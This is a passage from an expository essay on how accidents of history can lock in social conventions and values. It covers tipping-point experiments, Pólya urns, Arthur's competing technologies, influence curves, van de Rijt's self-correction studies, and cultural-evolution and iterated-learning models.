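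How the change happens matters more than the exact figure. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, it takes a larger minority to sway people with longer memories, though still well under half. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes simulations in which change was fast when the committed minority was above 25% and didn't happen in the time allowed when it was below 19%. Between those values, the outcome depended on the mix of people. Estimates from other studies range from 10% to 40%, and *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites changes to linguistic norms in English and Spanish that needed a minority of as little as 0.3%.

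A convention with a tipping point is very sensitive to accident when dissent is near that point, and hardly sensitive otherwise. If 5% of a society reject a custom, a few more or fewer dissenters will make no lasting difference, but if 24% reject it, one persuasive preacher might be enough to overturn it. Two reruns that differ only slightly could therefore end up with opposite customs if they reach the tipping point, and with identical ones if they don't. The confederates in the experiment won with a name that was no better than the old one, so the fact that a new custom replaced an old one is weak evidence that it is better.

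*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that in real life the first people to break a norm often suffer for it, even when many others privately have the same reasons to change. A norm can then outlive people's support for it and collapse suddenly when someone breaks it. Attitudes to smoking in public places and to same-sex marriage have changed greatly in many countries. In such cases accident might determine when a norm changes but have little effect on which way it changes.

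### Larger groups that converge

In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) found that larger groups differed less from each other than smaller groups did, even though more people bring more ideas and any of them could catch on. They created a series of 1,500 ambiguous shapes, each slightly different from the last, and asked 1,480 people to label them in a game that rewarded agreement. People played in pairs or in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50.

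The researchers compared the vocabularies of separate groups with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two groups share divided by the number that either uses. If two groups have 12 labels each and share eight, they use 16 labels between them and the index is 50%. The average index was 6% for groups of two, 35% for groups of 24, and 50% for groups of 50. The groups of 50 also divided the series of shapes at similar points. Giving the groups of two more rounds only fixed their different vocabularies more firmly.

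Groups converged because some labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occur to many people independently, while most labels occur to very few. Suppose 40% of people would think of "crab" for some shape and the rest would each think of something different. In a pair, there is a 36% chance that neither person thinks of "crab". In a group of 50, the chance that fewer than a quarter think of it is only about 1%, so "crab" nearly always has enough early users to spread.

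A large group therefore works like a large sample, in which one person's odd idea has little effect. But it reliably reproduces the habits its members started with. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Fifty people from a country without crabs would presumably also converge, but on a different word. A label's success also depends on more than how well it fits the shape. "Crab" often failed in pairs, and when Guilbeault and colleagues planted confederates who pushed the rare label "sumo" in six groups of 24, "sumo" beat "crab" in all six. The confederates made up 37% of each group, well above the usual tipping point.

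This seems to conflict with the political experiment, where worlds of about 230 people went in opposite directions. The order in which people act may explain much of the difference. In the labelling game, many people started at the same time and tried their own ideas before hearing many others. In the political survey, people answered one after another, so the first few influenced everyone who followed, and adding another thousand people at the end would not have changed who came first. The statements also had little appeal in themselves to either party, whereas "crab" appealed to more people than its rivals did from the start. Size should protect a society from accident mainly when many people form a view independently and their views already lean the same way. A custom that begins in hundreds of separate villages might meet those conditions, but one that begins at a royal court probably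 doesn't.

### Does any of this reach settled convictions?

Naming a shape is very different from condemning torture. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* warns against generalising across experiments on conventions, since some use drawings, others words and others opinions. In its model of opinions, coordinating with those around them did not lead people to a shared view unless institutions also played a part.

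Macy and colleagues deliberately left out settled convictions, and they accept that strong religious, cultural and ideological commitments affect people's opinions on issues such as reproductive rights. Centola and colleagues note that emotional commitment to a custom could add resistance that was absent in their players, who cared only about being paid. When they added a bias towards the established convention to their model, a committed minority needed to be only slightly larger to overturn it. But they modelled a slight preference for a familiar name, which is not much like a conviction that the alternative is evil.

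The reanalysis by Gelastopoulos and colleagues gives a rough idea of where the protection might begin. Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" to a question if they couldn't see anyone else's answer, so "yes" leads by 40 points. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that "no" can still gain a lasting majority if people care enough about which answer is ahead. Moving "no" from just behind to just ahead must raise the chance that the next person chooses it by more than the original 40-point lead. But the increase and the lead can't add up to more than 100 points, so the increase can't exceed the lead once the lead is above 50. A view that more than 75% of people would hold independently is therefore safe from this kind of accident, though it may not be safe from others, such as pressure that grows steadily with the size of the majority.

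Less widely shared views can shift, even on controversial questions. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people voted for a political candidate on the basis of trivial characteristics. They then learned the candidate's opinion on a controversial question. The researchers had assigned that opinion at random. Median agreement with the right-wing view was 56 among people whose candidate held it and 39 among people whose candidate held the left-wing view. However, the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal, and among Democrats the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

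Something similar happens outside experiments. Many ordinary Republicans reversed their position on wage and price controls when President Nixon introduced them in 1971, an example Macy and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller. If a party's voters will follow a leader they chose for other reasons, an accident that affects who leads the party can also affect what its voters believe.

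Even a perfect experiment on settled convictions would answer only part of the question, though. If people in every world went on condemning torture whatever they saw others say, we would know that the conviction is hard to dislodge now, but not whether it would have formed in every rerun of history. To find that out, we would have to start the worlds before anyone held the conviction, when it was as unfamiliar as robot lawyers were to Macy's participants. Equal pay for women was once a new idea too, and presumably most people had no firm opinion about it when they first heard of it. The choice of unfamiliar statements is therefore less of a weakness when the aim is to study how values begin.

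The harder problem is that the researchers also chose statements that barely favoured either side. When people first heard of equal pay, they already had strong views about marriage, work and fairness, and those views could have pushed them in the same direction in nearly every rerun. The experiments can show what happens when a new question is almost evenly balanced, but not how often new moral questions are that balanced.

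## When does an early accident last?

An accident three centuries ago can affect what people value today only if its effect has lasted. In the political experiment, early leads mostly lasted until the final participant answered, but in Music Lab the best songs eventually recovered from a false ranking. Whether a lead lasts depends largely on how strongly people respond to it. An urn of coloured balls is the simplest way to see why.

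### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw, just as each download of a song made another download of it more likely.

After two draws, the urn holds four balls. The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of drawing blue twice is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every possible number of red balls has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), as Mailler shows in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (2023). When the urn holds 100 balls, it is as likely to contain one red ball as 50 or 99. In the long run, the share of red can be anything between 0 and 1.

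Within a single run, however, the share settles. Once there are 1,000 balls, adding another changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One run might settle near 12% red and the next near 83%, mostly because of the first few draws. Starting with more balls reduces the effect of early draws. If there are ten of each colour at the start, about 95% of runs end between 29% and 71% red.

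Mailler also describes a second process that gives exactly the same results. A number between 0 and 1 is chosen at random, say 0.7, and from then on each added ball is red with probability 0.7, whatever is in the urn. Nobody watching a single run, however long, could tell which process produced it. Similarly, if 70% of a society has held some view for centuries, its people may have had a fixed 70% inclination towards it all along, or the view may have reached 70% because of who spoke first. Rerunning the society's history would distinguish the two explanations, because a fixed inclination would bring every rerun back to about 70%.

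Under some kinds of feedback, the starting mix doesn't affect the final one. If we add a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, the urn always approaches half red and half blue. Under many other rules, too, the final share of red balls is the same whether the urn began with one ball of each colour or with a million red balls and one blue.

### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur used the same kind of feedback to study markets. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side is far enough ahead, everybody joins it, and a dog running into the road early on might decide which side gets ahead.

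In the formal model, buyers choose between technologies A and B. Half of them, the R-buyers, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-buyers, prefer B. Both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. An R-buyer gets

a + r · n(A) from technology A, and b + r · n(B) from technology B

Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters of each technology, a is greater than b, and r is the value each earlier adopter adds. The payoffs for S-buyers have the same form, with the preference reversed. Buyers arrive in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

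Suppose an R-buyer's preference for A is worth 2 units and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first, R-buyers take A and S-buyers take B, so A's lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game. But if B ever leads by more than 20, its extra adopters are worth more to R-buyers than their own preference, and they start taking B as well. If the S-buyers' preference is equally strong, they switch to A when A leads by more than 20. One of these switches must happen eventually, and it takes 441 buyers on average. After that, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes, every newcomer chooses the same technology, whatever their natural preference.

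When a technology's payoff rises with its popularity, an early lead can grow until that technology takes over the market. Arthur calls this lock-in. The winner may be the worse technology in the long run, even though every buyer is rational and knows the current payoffs, and a small subsidy for the loser would no longer reverse the outcome. If popularity lowers the payoffs instead, neither technology can take over the market. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once the good dam sites are taken.

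The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed example of lock-in. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, so QWERTY survived even though the later Dvorak layout was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. If they are right, QWERTY may still have won by accident, but the accident did typists little harm. This argument has lasted for decades even though anyone can measure typing speed. Moral codes are harder to compare because we have no similar measure for them.

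Arthur's model suits customs that are more useful when others share them. As an article on *path dependence* at EH.net notes, a railway gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to, and people presumably gain in the same way from sharing a calendar or a language. The model suits the belief that torture is wrong less well, since that belief is not obviously more useful to someone whose neighbours share it, unless they punish dissenters. Neither the urn nor Arthur's model includes deliberate strategy. *History Matters* makes this point about the urn, which leaves out firms that use prices to gain a market. Many missionaries and conquerors have also spread their values deliberately.

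### Influence curves

An influence curve can describe all of these kinds of feedback. It gives the probability f(x) that the next person chooses an option, where x is the option's share of past choices. After n choices, the share changes on average by

(f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

The share therefore tends to rise where the graph of f(x) is above the diagonal line f(x) = x, and to fall where it is below. The changes also shrink as n grows, so early choices matter most. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the mathematics of this model, which is named after the three mathematicians who analysed it in 1980.

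The Pólya urn's curve is the diagonal, so no share is more stable than any other. Most other curves cross the diagonal at a few points, and the share ends up at one of them. If the curve goes from above the diagonal to below it, the crossing is a stable equilibrium. A share slightly above that point falls back and one slightly below it rises, like Beatty's marble returning to the bottom of its bowl. If the curve goes from below to above, the equilibrium is unstable, and a small deviation in either direction grows.

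Gelastopoulos and colleagues apply this to a choice between two options, A and B, where A has less intrinsic appeal. They define the difference in appeal, d, as the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A when the two are equally popular. If people then choose B 60% of the time and A 40%, d is 0.2. Gelastopoulos and colleagues use "lock-in" more narrowly than Arthur, only for a lasting majority for A, and call the process self-correcting if no such majority is possible.

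Lock-in is possible if and only if the curve for A rises above the diagonal somewhere beyond x = 0.5. Otherwise, every majority for A tends to shrink. A curve that rises above the diagonal there must cross back below it before x reaches 1, because some people would choose B even if everyone before them had chosen A. That crossing is a stable equilibrium with A in the majority, and the share has some chance of ending there.

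Many models of social influence use a smooth S-shaped curve:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 + d) / (1 − d)) · exp(b(1 − 2x)))

The parameter b measures how strongly people respond to popularity. With d = 0.2, the curve rises above the diagonal beyond one half only if b is greater than about 3. At b = 4, there is an unstable equilibrium at about 60%. If early accidents push A's share well past that point, it tends to climb to about 96%, and otherwise it falls to about 1%. When influence grows smoothly, an accident strong enough to last usually produces near-unanimity.

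### The marginal majority effect

People may also care which option is ahead, regardless of the size of its lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues define the marginal majority effect, M, as the sudden increase in the probability of choosing an option when it goes from just behind to just ahead. On the graph, M is a vertical jump in the curve at x = 0.5.

At a tie, the probability of choosing A is (1 − d)/2. Half of the jump lies above this value and half below it, so when A is just ahead the probability is

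(1 − d)/2 + M/2 = 1/2 + (M − d)/2

If M is greater than d, this is more than one half. The curve is then above the diagonal just to the right of x = 0.5, and lock-in is possible.

In the simplest case, the curve is flat on both sides of the jump, so people care only about which option leads. Let d = 0.2 and M = 0.3. People choose A with probability 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 when it is ahead and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 when it is behind, so its share can settle at either 55% or 25%. If M is only 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35. A majority for A then can't last, because people choose A only 45% of the time even when it leads. Once A falls behind, its share settles at 35%.

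With flat curves and M = 0.3 again, we can also calculate how often A, the weaker option, wins. Once A moves one choice ahead, the chance that B never catches up is 1 − 0.45/0.55, or about 18%. Once B moves one ahead, the chance that A never catches up is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 67%. At a tie, A gets the next choice 40% of the time, so the chance that A then goes ahead for good is 0.4 × 0.18, or about 7%. For B it is 0.6 × 0.67, or about 40%. Otherwise they tie again and the same odds apply. A therefore wins in about 7/(7 + 40), or 15%, of reruns.

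If an accident gives A a lead of ten choices at the start, that figure rises to about 89%. With M = 0.1, the same accident makes no lasting difference, since A loses its lead after another 100 choices on average. So a modest difference in how people respond to a narrow lead determines whether an early accident lasts.

A marginal majority effect can also make a small majority permanent. The smooth curves considered earlier give either a large majority for A or no majority for it, but here 55% of people can keep choosing the weaker option indefinitely. So when a society has long been split 55 to 45 on a question, the more appealing view may be the one held by the 45%.

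### Do early errors correct themselves?

In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that social influence is usually too weak in practice to lock in an early accident. In his example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by accident 95% of the first group choose it. If later people give equal weight to their own preferences and to the crowd, they choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once a second group as large as the first has chosen, A's overall share has dropped to 75%. The next people see a smaller majority for A and choose it less than half the time, so the early lead fades even though it influenced later choices.

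The influence curve f(x) = (0.15 + x)/2 meets the diagonal only at 15%, so correction is certain, but it can be slow. According to a result Franchini gives for straight-line curves, the distance between A's share and 15% shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of choices. For A to lose its majority, that distance has to fall from 80 points to 35, so the total has to grow to about 5.2 times its starting number. An error shared by the first 1,000 people would therefore still have a majority after 4,000 more people had chosen. People who see only their contemporaries' choices would correct it faster, because old choices would drop out of the count.

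Van de Rijt reanalysed six experimental studies in which researchers had made inferior or equally good options look popular. In each of them, people followed the crowd to some extent, but too few did so to keep the crowd's lead at its original size. Some of the results were:

- In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone before them gave an obviously wrong answer, they agreed with it 37% of the time. When one person had given the right answer, this fell to 9%.
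- In a guessing game where, in theory, rational players should copy a unanimous crowd, a wrong answer with about 90% support got 77% of the next guesses. One with about 64% support got 57%.
- A petition that showed over a million signatures persuaded 67% of people to sign, compared with 62% for one that showed fewer than 100.

The same was true even of Music Lab's false ranking, which had seemed self-fulfilling for most songs. Van de Rijt compared each song with the one it had swapped download counts with. In all 20 pairs where the swap had favoured the worse song, that song's share of the pair's downloads then shrank. In the original experiments, which used real counts, the songs' popularity moved closer to their intrinsic appeal between the first and second halves in 15 of the 16 worlds.

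None of these studies ran long enough to show a complete recovery, so van de Rijt designed one that would. He gave 5,068 people seven choices, such as which of two artworks they preferred or which of two film stars would make a better president. In each pair, 31% to 41% of a control group chose the weaker option. He gave that option a false lead of about 93%, with at least 100 earlier votes against fewer than ten. About half of the first 100 people who saw these counts chose it, and later people chose it less often. By the end, the stronger option had a majority in all seven cases.

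This is good evidence against lock-in through imitation alone, but weaker evidence against lock-in in general, because everyone could see both options and nobody was penalized for choosing the unpopular one. In a further condition, van de Rijt showed 550 people only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded it as the participant's choice. The weaker option now locked in for two of the seven questions. Van de Rijt concludes that we should look for the causes of lock-in mainly in what keeps people from trying alternatives. This exception is important for values, because most children in history grew up with one religion and one set of marriage customs, and had little chance to try any others.

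Self-correction also restores only the order of the options. Music Lab's charts came to resemble the independent ranking more closely, but the gaps in popularity between songs remained larger than they would have been without social influence. An AI might therefore learn correctly which of two values more people hold but be wrong about how much more support it has.

### Who sees the size of the lead?

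Macy and colleagues knew of this work when they ran their political experiment, but they question how far it applies to politics. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song raised its visible count, so individual departures from the majority added up. But people usually know only which party supports a policy, not how large that support is. A Democrat who breaks with the party may influence a few friends, but doesn't change what everyone else believes about the party's position.

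They hid the size of the lead from participants for this reason. When the size is hidden, a deviation affects the next person only if it reverses the lead, and the longer a lead lasts, the more deviations it takes to reverse it. They compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no convergence, either among the worlds or between the worlds and the control group.

The two positions don't conflict if M and d differed between the experiments. To test this, Gelastopoulos and colleagues, who include van de Rijt, estimated both quantities for 57 questions. Seven came from van de Rijt's experiment, 20 from Macy's, and 30 from a quiz that Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt had run in many parallel worlds, with puzzles about pictures, art and geometry. The researchers counted a question as locked in if the option with less intrinsic appeal was ahead at the end of at least one world.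 (For Macy's data, they compared the two parties' support for a statement instead of the two answers.)

Lock-in occurred for 27 of the 28 questions where M was greater than d, but for only 5 of the other 29. In van de Rijt's experiment, M was substantial for several questions (between 7 and 23 percentage points for five of them), but d happened to be large for the same questions. In Macy's experiment, M was substantial for almost every statement and d was moderate. The quiz fell between the two, with lock-in on only some questions.

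Twenty of the 28 questions with M above d came from Macy's experiment, whose display was bound to produce a marginal majority effect if people responded to it at all. The quiz, which showed participants exact counts, is therefore the more demanding test, and on several of its questions the effect was still large enough for lock-in. But only 100 people took part in each of the quiz's longer worlds, so some of the weaker options that led at the end might have fallen behind later. The main analysis also used the same data to estimate M and to check for lock-in, though the results were similar with separate data for each.

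The reanalysis supports Macy and colleagues' claim that early accidents can last, and van de Rijt's claim that visible popularity isn't enough to make them last. It doesn't show how common lasting accidents are in general, because the experimenters chose the questions.

Groups of AI agents seem to correct themselves less reliably than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Macy and three colleagues applied van de Rijt's test to 13 language models. When songs were listed by popularity, the change between the first and second halves averaged close to zero, so early errors mostly remained. More capable models followed the herd less but did not necessarily correct its errors. The comparison with people is rough because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music. Still, where AI raters herd, collecting more ratings might not remove an early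 mistake.

### What would have to be measured for moral values?

For a moral question, we would need to know d, the difference between the two answers' appeal to people who can't see what others think. We would also need M, or preferably the whole influence curve, since a smooth curve can produce lock-in without any jump if it is steep enough. Restricted choice produced lock-in where visible counts did not, so we would also need to know how many people ever seriously consider the less popular answer.

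Nobody seems to have measured these for moral values. The 57 questions cover politics, facts and taste. The closest to moral values are Macy and colleagues' statements about obedience and group loyalty, which the team chose because the statements had a small d.

The other results hint at what affects M. In the quiz, the effect was largest for geometry, where the right answer takes expertise, and smaller for judging pictures, which takes none. It also seemed smaller for matters of taste. Gelastopoulos and colleagues suggest that people follow the majority when they are unsure of their own judgement. If so, M for a moral question may depend on whether people treat it as a matter of expertise or a matter of taste. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer that others might know better has a reason to follow even a narrow majority, unless they are already certain of their own answer.

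Suppose M for moral questions were 0.2, near the top of the range in van de Rijt's experiment. A marginal majority effect of that size would make lock-in possible only where d is below 0.2, meaning that fewer than 60% of people would choose the more appealing answer on their own. The question of torture would fall well outside that range, but many disputes about etiquette, inheritance or sexual conduct might fall within it. However, 0.2 is a guess based on choices where nothing was at stake. Social punishment could make M larger for moral questions, and strong conviction could make it smaller.

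Measuring M and d for new moral questions looks feasible. Researchers could ask whether it is wrong to make a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, for example. They would put the question to a control group and to several worlds whose members see exact counts of earlier answers, then estimate the curve as Gelastopoulos and colleagues did. Measuring M and d for old questions would be much harder, because people in any control group today would already know what most people around them think.

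## Do values drift or converge over generations?

In a Pólya urn, every ball stays for good, so the first few draws permanently affect the mix. But people die, and their children have to learn values for themselves. A value can change each time someone learns it, so over many generations the effect of an early accident might disappear, or new accidents might add to it.

Models of cultural evolution treat a value as a variant, one of several versions of a trait that people acquire from each other. "Settle disputes by duel" and "settle disputes in court" are two variants of the same trait. A variant can also be a whole outlook, as in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, call culture a system of inheritance because we get much of our behaviour by imitation, roughly as we get genes from our parents.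 The models follow the share of people who hold each variant from one generation to the next.

### Copying the majority and copying what appeals

Suppose each child copies one adult chosen at random. The share of each variant then stays the same on average, but luck moves it up or down a little, which is called cultural drift. If half of a village's 25 adults hold a value, the share in the next generation will typically differ from half by about 10 percentage points. In a population of 10,000, it will differ by about half a point. These changes add up until one variant, determined purely by chance, dies out. This takes about 35 generations on average in the village and nearly 14,000 in the larger population.

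Most people don't copy at random. In conformist transmission, learners are disproportionately likely to adopt the more common variant. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) explain in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that if three of the four people a child observes share a variant, a conformist child adopts it with a probability of more than three quarters. A child who copied one of the four at random would adopt it with a probability of exactly three quarters.

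Even a slight excess matters over many generations. In a formula that *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses, a child adopts variant A with probability

P(A) = xᶠ / (xᶠ + (1 − x)ᶠ)

where x is A's current share and f is the strength of conformity. With f = 1, copying is random. With f = 1.1, a variant with a 60% share rises only to 61% in the next generation, but it passes 99% after 26 generations. When there are more than two variants, the winner may start with much less than half. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* reports that if conformist learners each observe three people, the variant that was most common at the start takes over, so a value that 70% of people reject could win because the other 70% disagree among themselves.

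Learners can also favour a variant for its content, regardless of who holds it, which is called content bias. The philosopher Shaun Nichols looked for this bias in an old book of European manners. Most of the book's rules against disgusting behaviour survive today, while most of its other rules do not.

A simple model combines conformity with content bias. It takes an equation of Boyd and Richerson's, which *Conformity in mate choice* sets out, and adds a term for the value's own advantage:

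p′ = p + p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) + s]

Here p is the share of people who hold the value, p′ is the share in the next generation, D is the pull of the majority, and s is the value's own advantage. The value spreads if the expression in square brackets is positive, which happens when p is above (1 − s/D)/2. With D = 0.3 and s = 0.1, that threshold is one third. If 40% of people hold the value at the start, about 90% hold it after 17 generations. If 30% hold it at the start, only about 10% do after 20 generations. Two reruns that began 10 percentage points apart could therefore have opposite values within 500 years, although the value is equally appealing in both.

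Once s exceeds D, the threshold disappears and the value spreads however few people hold it at first. With s = 0.4 and the same D, it grows from 1% to half the population in about 30 generations. An accident could then delay its spread but not stop it, unless it killed off the last few supporters.

The model may overstate the power of majorities. The people in van de Rijt's experiment followed false majorities much less often than even random copying would predict. But small children who have met only one way of treating elders or animals can't compare the options as those adults could, so they may fit the model better. Boyd and colleagues also cite experiments that did find a conformist bias. Nobody seems to have measured D and s for moral values, or the influence curves that describe how people choose those values within one generation.

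### Punishment can hold almost any norm in place

A norm can also persist because people punish those who break it. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models of punishment that Boyd and Richerson published in 1992. In one, punishers make free riders cooperate, but people who cooperate and leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers. The population ends up as a mixture of all three types. In the other, people also punish anyone who fails to punish, and then almost any behaviour can become stable.

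Punishment can sustain a norm even when everyone would prefer to drop it. Suppose a taboo on fish deprives each person of 2 units of food a year, and helping to punish violators uses up 1 more. Anyone who breaks the taboo or refuses to help punish violators suffers a punishment worth 10 units. Each person then does best by obeying the taboo and enforcing it, even if all of them would rather eat fish. The calculation would be the same for a rule against theft. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that such mechanisms can stabilise.

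Enforcing a norm takes little effort once nearly everyone obeys it, because there is hardly anyone left to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) found that even a weak tendency to conform is then enough to stop people from leaving the punishing to others.

Krasnow and colleagues think it is premature to conclude that punishment can stabilise anything, and they doubt that people punish those who fail to punish. In their simulations, agents sometimes punished free riders, who then cooperated whenever the agent who had punished them was present. Cooperation evolved easily without selection between groups. If the same was true of our ancestors, cooperation should appear in nearly every rerun of history. But the agents could punish only free riders, so the simulations can't show whether people would enforce a useless taboo just as effectively.

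### Which group's norms survive?

If many norms can be stable, separate groups may settle on different ones, and strong social learning can preserve these differences despite migration. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people, with half the groups starting with one norm and half with another. People took 2% of their role models from other groups and tended to copy whoever was doing better. When this tendency was weak, differences between groups fell to about a fifth of the total variation in the population. When it was strong, the differences stayed at about four fifths, because newcomers soon learned that they did better by following the local norm.

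The same mechanism can keep a norm that would benefit every group from spreading beyond the place where it began, if the first few people to try it elsewhere do badly. Boyd and colleagues describe two ways such a norm can still spread. If people copy mainly from neighbouring groups, one group's success can lead enough people in the groups next to it to adopt the norm that it takes hold there, and then in their neighbours. The norm can also spread through selection between cultures, if groups without it die out more often.

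They simulated the second case with 50 groups of 1,000 people, only one of which had the beneficial norm at first. Groups without it had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, and people from a surviving group resettled the empty land. The norm spread, and a rough calculation from these rates suggests that half the groups would have it after about 260 years and 90% after about 400. A group can die out even if its members survive. Richerson and colleagues recount that among clans in highland New Guinea, most members of a defeated clan fled and joined other groups, whose customs they presumably had to learn.

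Selection between cultures should make some values depend less on historical accident. If a norm helps groups survive, and some group discovers it each time history is rerun, most reruns should end up with it. But customs that make no difference to survival will spread along with the successful groups' useful ones. If the group with the best irrigation rules happens to bury its dead facing east, a whole region may end up doing the same.

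Convergence through competition also doesn't mean that people would approve of the result. Farming societies could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory, and nearly everyone eventually became a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, as Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He doubts that most people would have chosen farming, given the choice. If history were rerun, farming might well spread again, but that wouldn't show it was an improvement.

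### Learners who return to the same values

Values might also converge without competition, if people tend to shift them towards the same point each time they pass them on. The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls such points cultural attractors. Suppose people rate how harshly to punish theft from 0 to 100, and each generation moves halfway from what it was taught towards 60. A society that starts at 0 goes to 30, then 45, then 52.5, and is within one point of 60 after six generations, or about 150 years. A society that starts at 100 is also within one point of 60 by then, so it would be hard to tell from their views which society was which.

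With two attractors, however, history matters again. If people whose teachers are below 50 move towards 20 and the rest move towards 80, the starting point determines the outcome. Henrich and Boyd (2002) used models to dispute several conclusions researchers had drawn from the idea of attractors. Strong attractors might help a majority keep its position, since a learner who copies a severe teacher a little inaccurately would still end up at the severe attractor.

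Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a more exact result. They studied iterated learning, in which each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Their subject was language, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what people learn. Each learner begins with a prior, the probability they give to each hypothesis h before seeing any evidence. After seeing the teacher's behaviour d, they update by Bayes' rule:

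P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

The learner then chooses a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities and acts on it. The next learner's only evidence is those acts. If all learners share the same prior, the probability that someone far down the chain holds hypothesis h approaches its prior probability, P(h), whatever the first learner saw. This happens because the prior affects every generation, while the first learner's evidence enters the chain only once.

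For example, suppose there are two values, mercy and severity, and the prior for mercy is 70%. Each learner sees one act, which matches the teacher's value 95% of the time. A learner who sees a severe act gives mercy a probability of

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 11%

If we also allow for misleading acts, the pupil of a severe teacher becomes merciful about 15.3% of the time, and the pupil of a merciful teacher becomes severe about 6.5% of the time. These switches balance when a learner has a 70% chance of being merciful, or 15.3/(15.3 + 6.5), which is the same as the prior.

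Griffiths and Kalish found that if learners instead always adopt the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount of evidence as well as the prior. In this example, the long-run chance of mercy would be 50% if learners saw one act and 96% if they saw ten, so a moderate shared preference can turn into near-unanimity.

Psychologists have tested iterated learning in the laboratory by using one person's answers as the next person's lesson. In experiments with languages, the final languages depended on both the learners' biases and the structure of the things they had to describe. If that holds for values too, facts such as the long helplessness of human infants could lead societies with different histories towards similar values. But participants in these experiments, like those in Music Lab, don't have to live with what they choose.

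*Model 16*, a tutorial on iterated learning, notes that people's priors may themselves come from their culture. A child who has heard a religion's stories about forgiveness may expect mercy before seeing anyone punished. If that society had ended up with a different religion, its learners would have had a different prior, and their chains would have converged on something else. The theorem therefore supports convergence between reruns of history only for the parts of the prior that all of them share, such as any that come from human biology.

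### How long does it take?

In the case of two values, the distance from the prior shrinks each generation by a factor of

1 − q₁₂ − q₂₁

where q₁₂ and q₂₁ are the probabilities that a pupil switches away from the teacher's value in each direction. In the example with one observed act, this is 1 − 0.153 − 0.065, or about 0.78, so half the effect of the starting value is gone after about three generations.

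The more evidence learners see, the more accurately they learn, and the longer the effect of an accident lasts. If learners see five acts instead of one, half the effect takes about 136 generations, or 3,400 years, to disappear. If they see ten, it takes about 9,400 generations, or some 230,000 years, which is most of the time our species has existed. Children see their parents do far more than ten things. Their parents' behaviour may be a less reliable guide than in the example, but we still can't learn much about the last 300 years from a theorem about what happens eventually. If learning were perfect, both switching probabilities would be zero, and the first learner's value would last for ever.

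Economists have a related result about conventions. If people nearly always choose the best response to what others are doing but occasionally experiment or make mistakes, a society will sometimes jump from one convention to another. As experiments and mistakes become rarer, the society in the long run spends nearly all its time in the convention that is hardest to leave, which is called stochastically stable. Peyton Young developed this result in the 1990s, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob.

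Suppose a new custom is the better choice for each person once more than a third of the group follow it, and the old custom is better until then. In every generation, each person independently has a 5% chance of choosing the worse custom. A group of ten switches to the new custom only when at least four people choose it by mistake in the same generation, which happens about once in 970 generations. It switches back only when at least seven people make a mistake together, which happens about once in 12 million generations. In the long run, the group will therefore follow the new custom nearly all the time, whichever custom it began with. But a group that begins with the old custom will take about 24,000 years, on average, to switch. In a group of 100, at least 34 people have to make a mistake together, and the average wait is roughly eight billion billion generations, far longer than the age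 of the universe.

Real societies change faster than this, partly because they contain many small groups. Among 1,000 separate bands of ten, about one would switch each generation, and its neighbours might then copy it. Change is also faster because people don't make their mistakes independently. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where the weather changes and low-status fishermen suddenly become the main providers of food. If the fishermen happen to be unusually cooperative, people who copy them for their fishing may also copy their cooperation, and the whole village may switch to a new norm.

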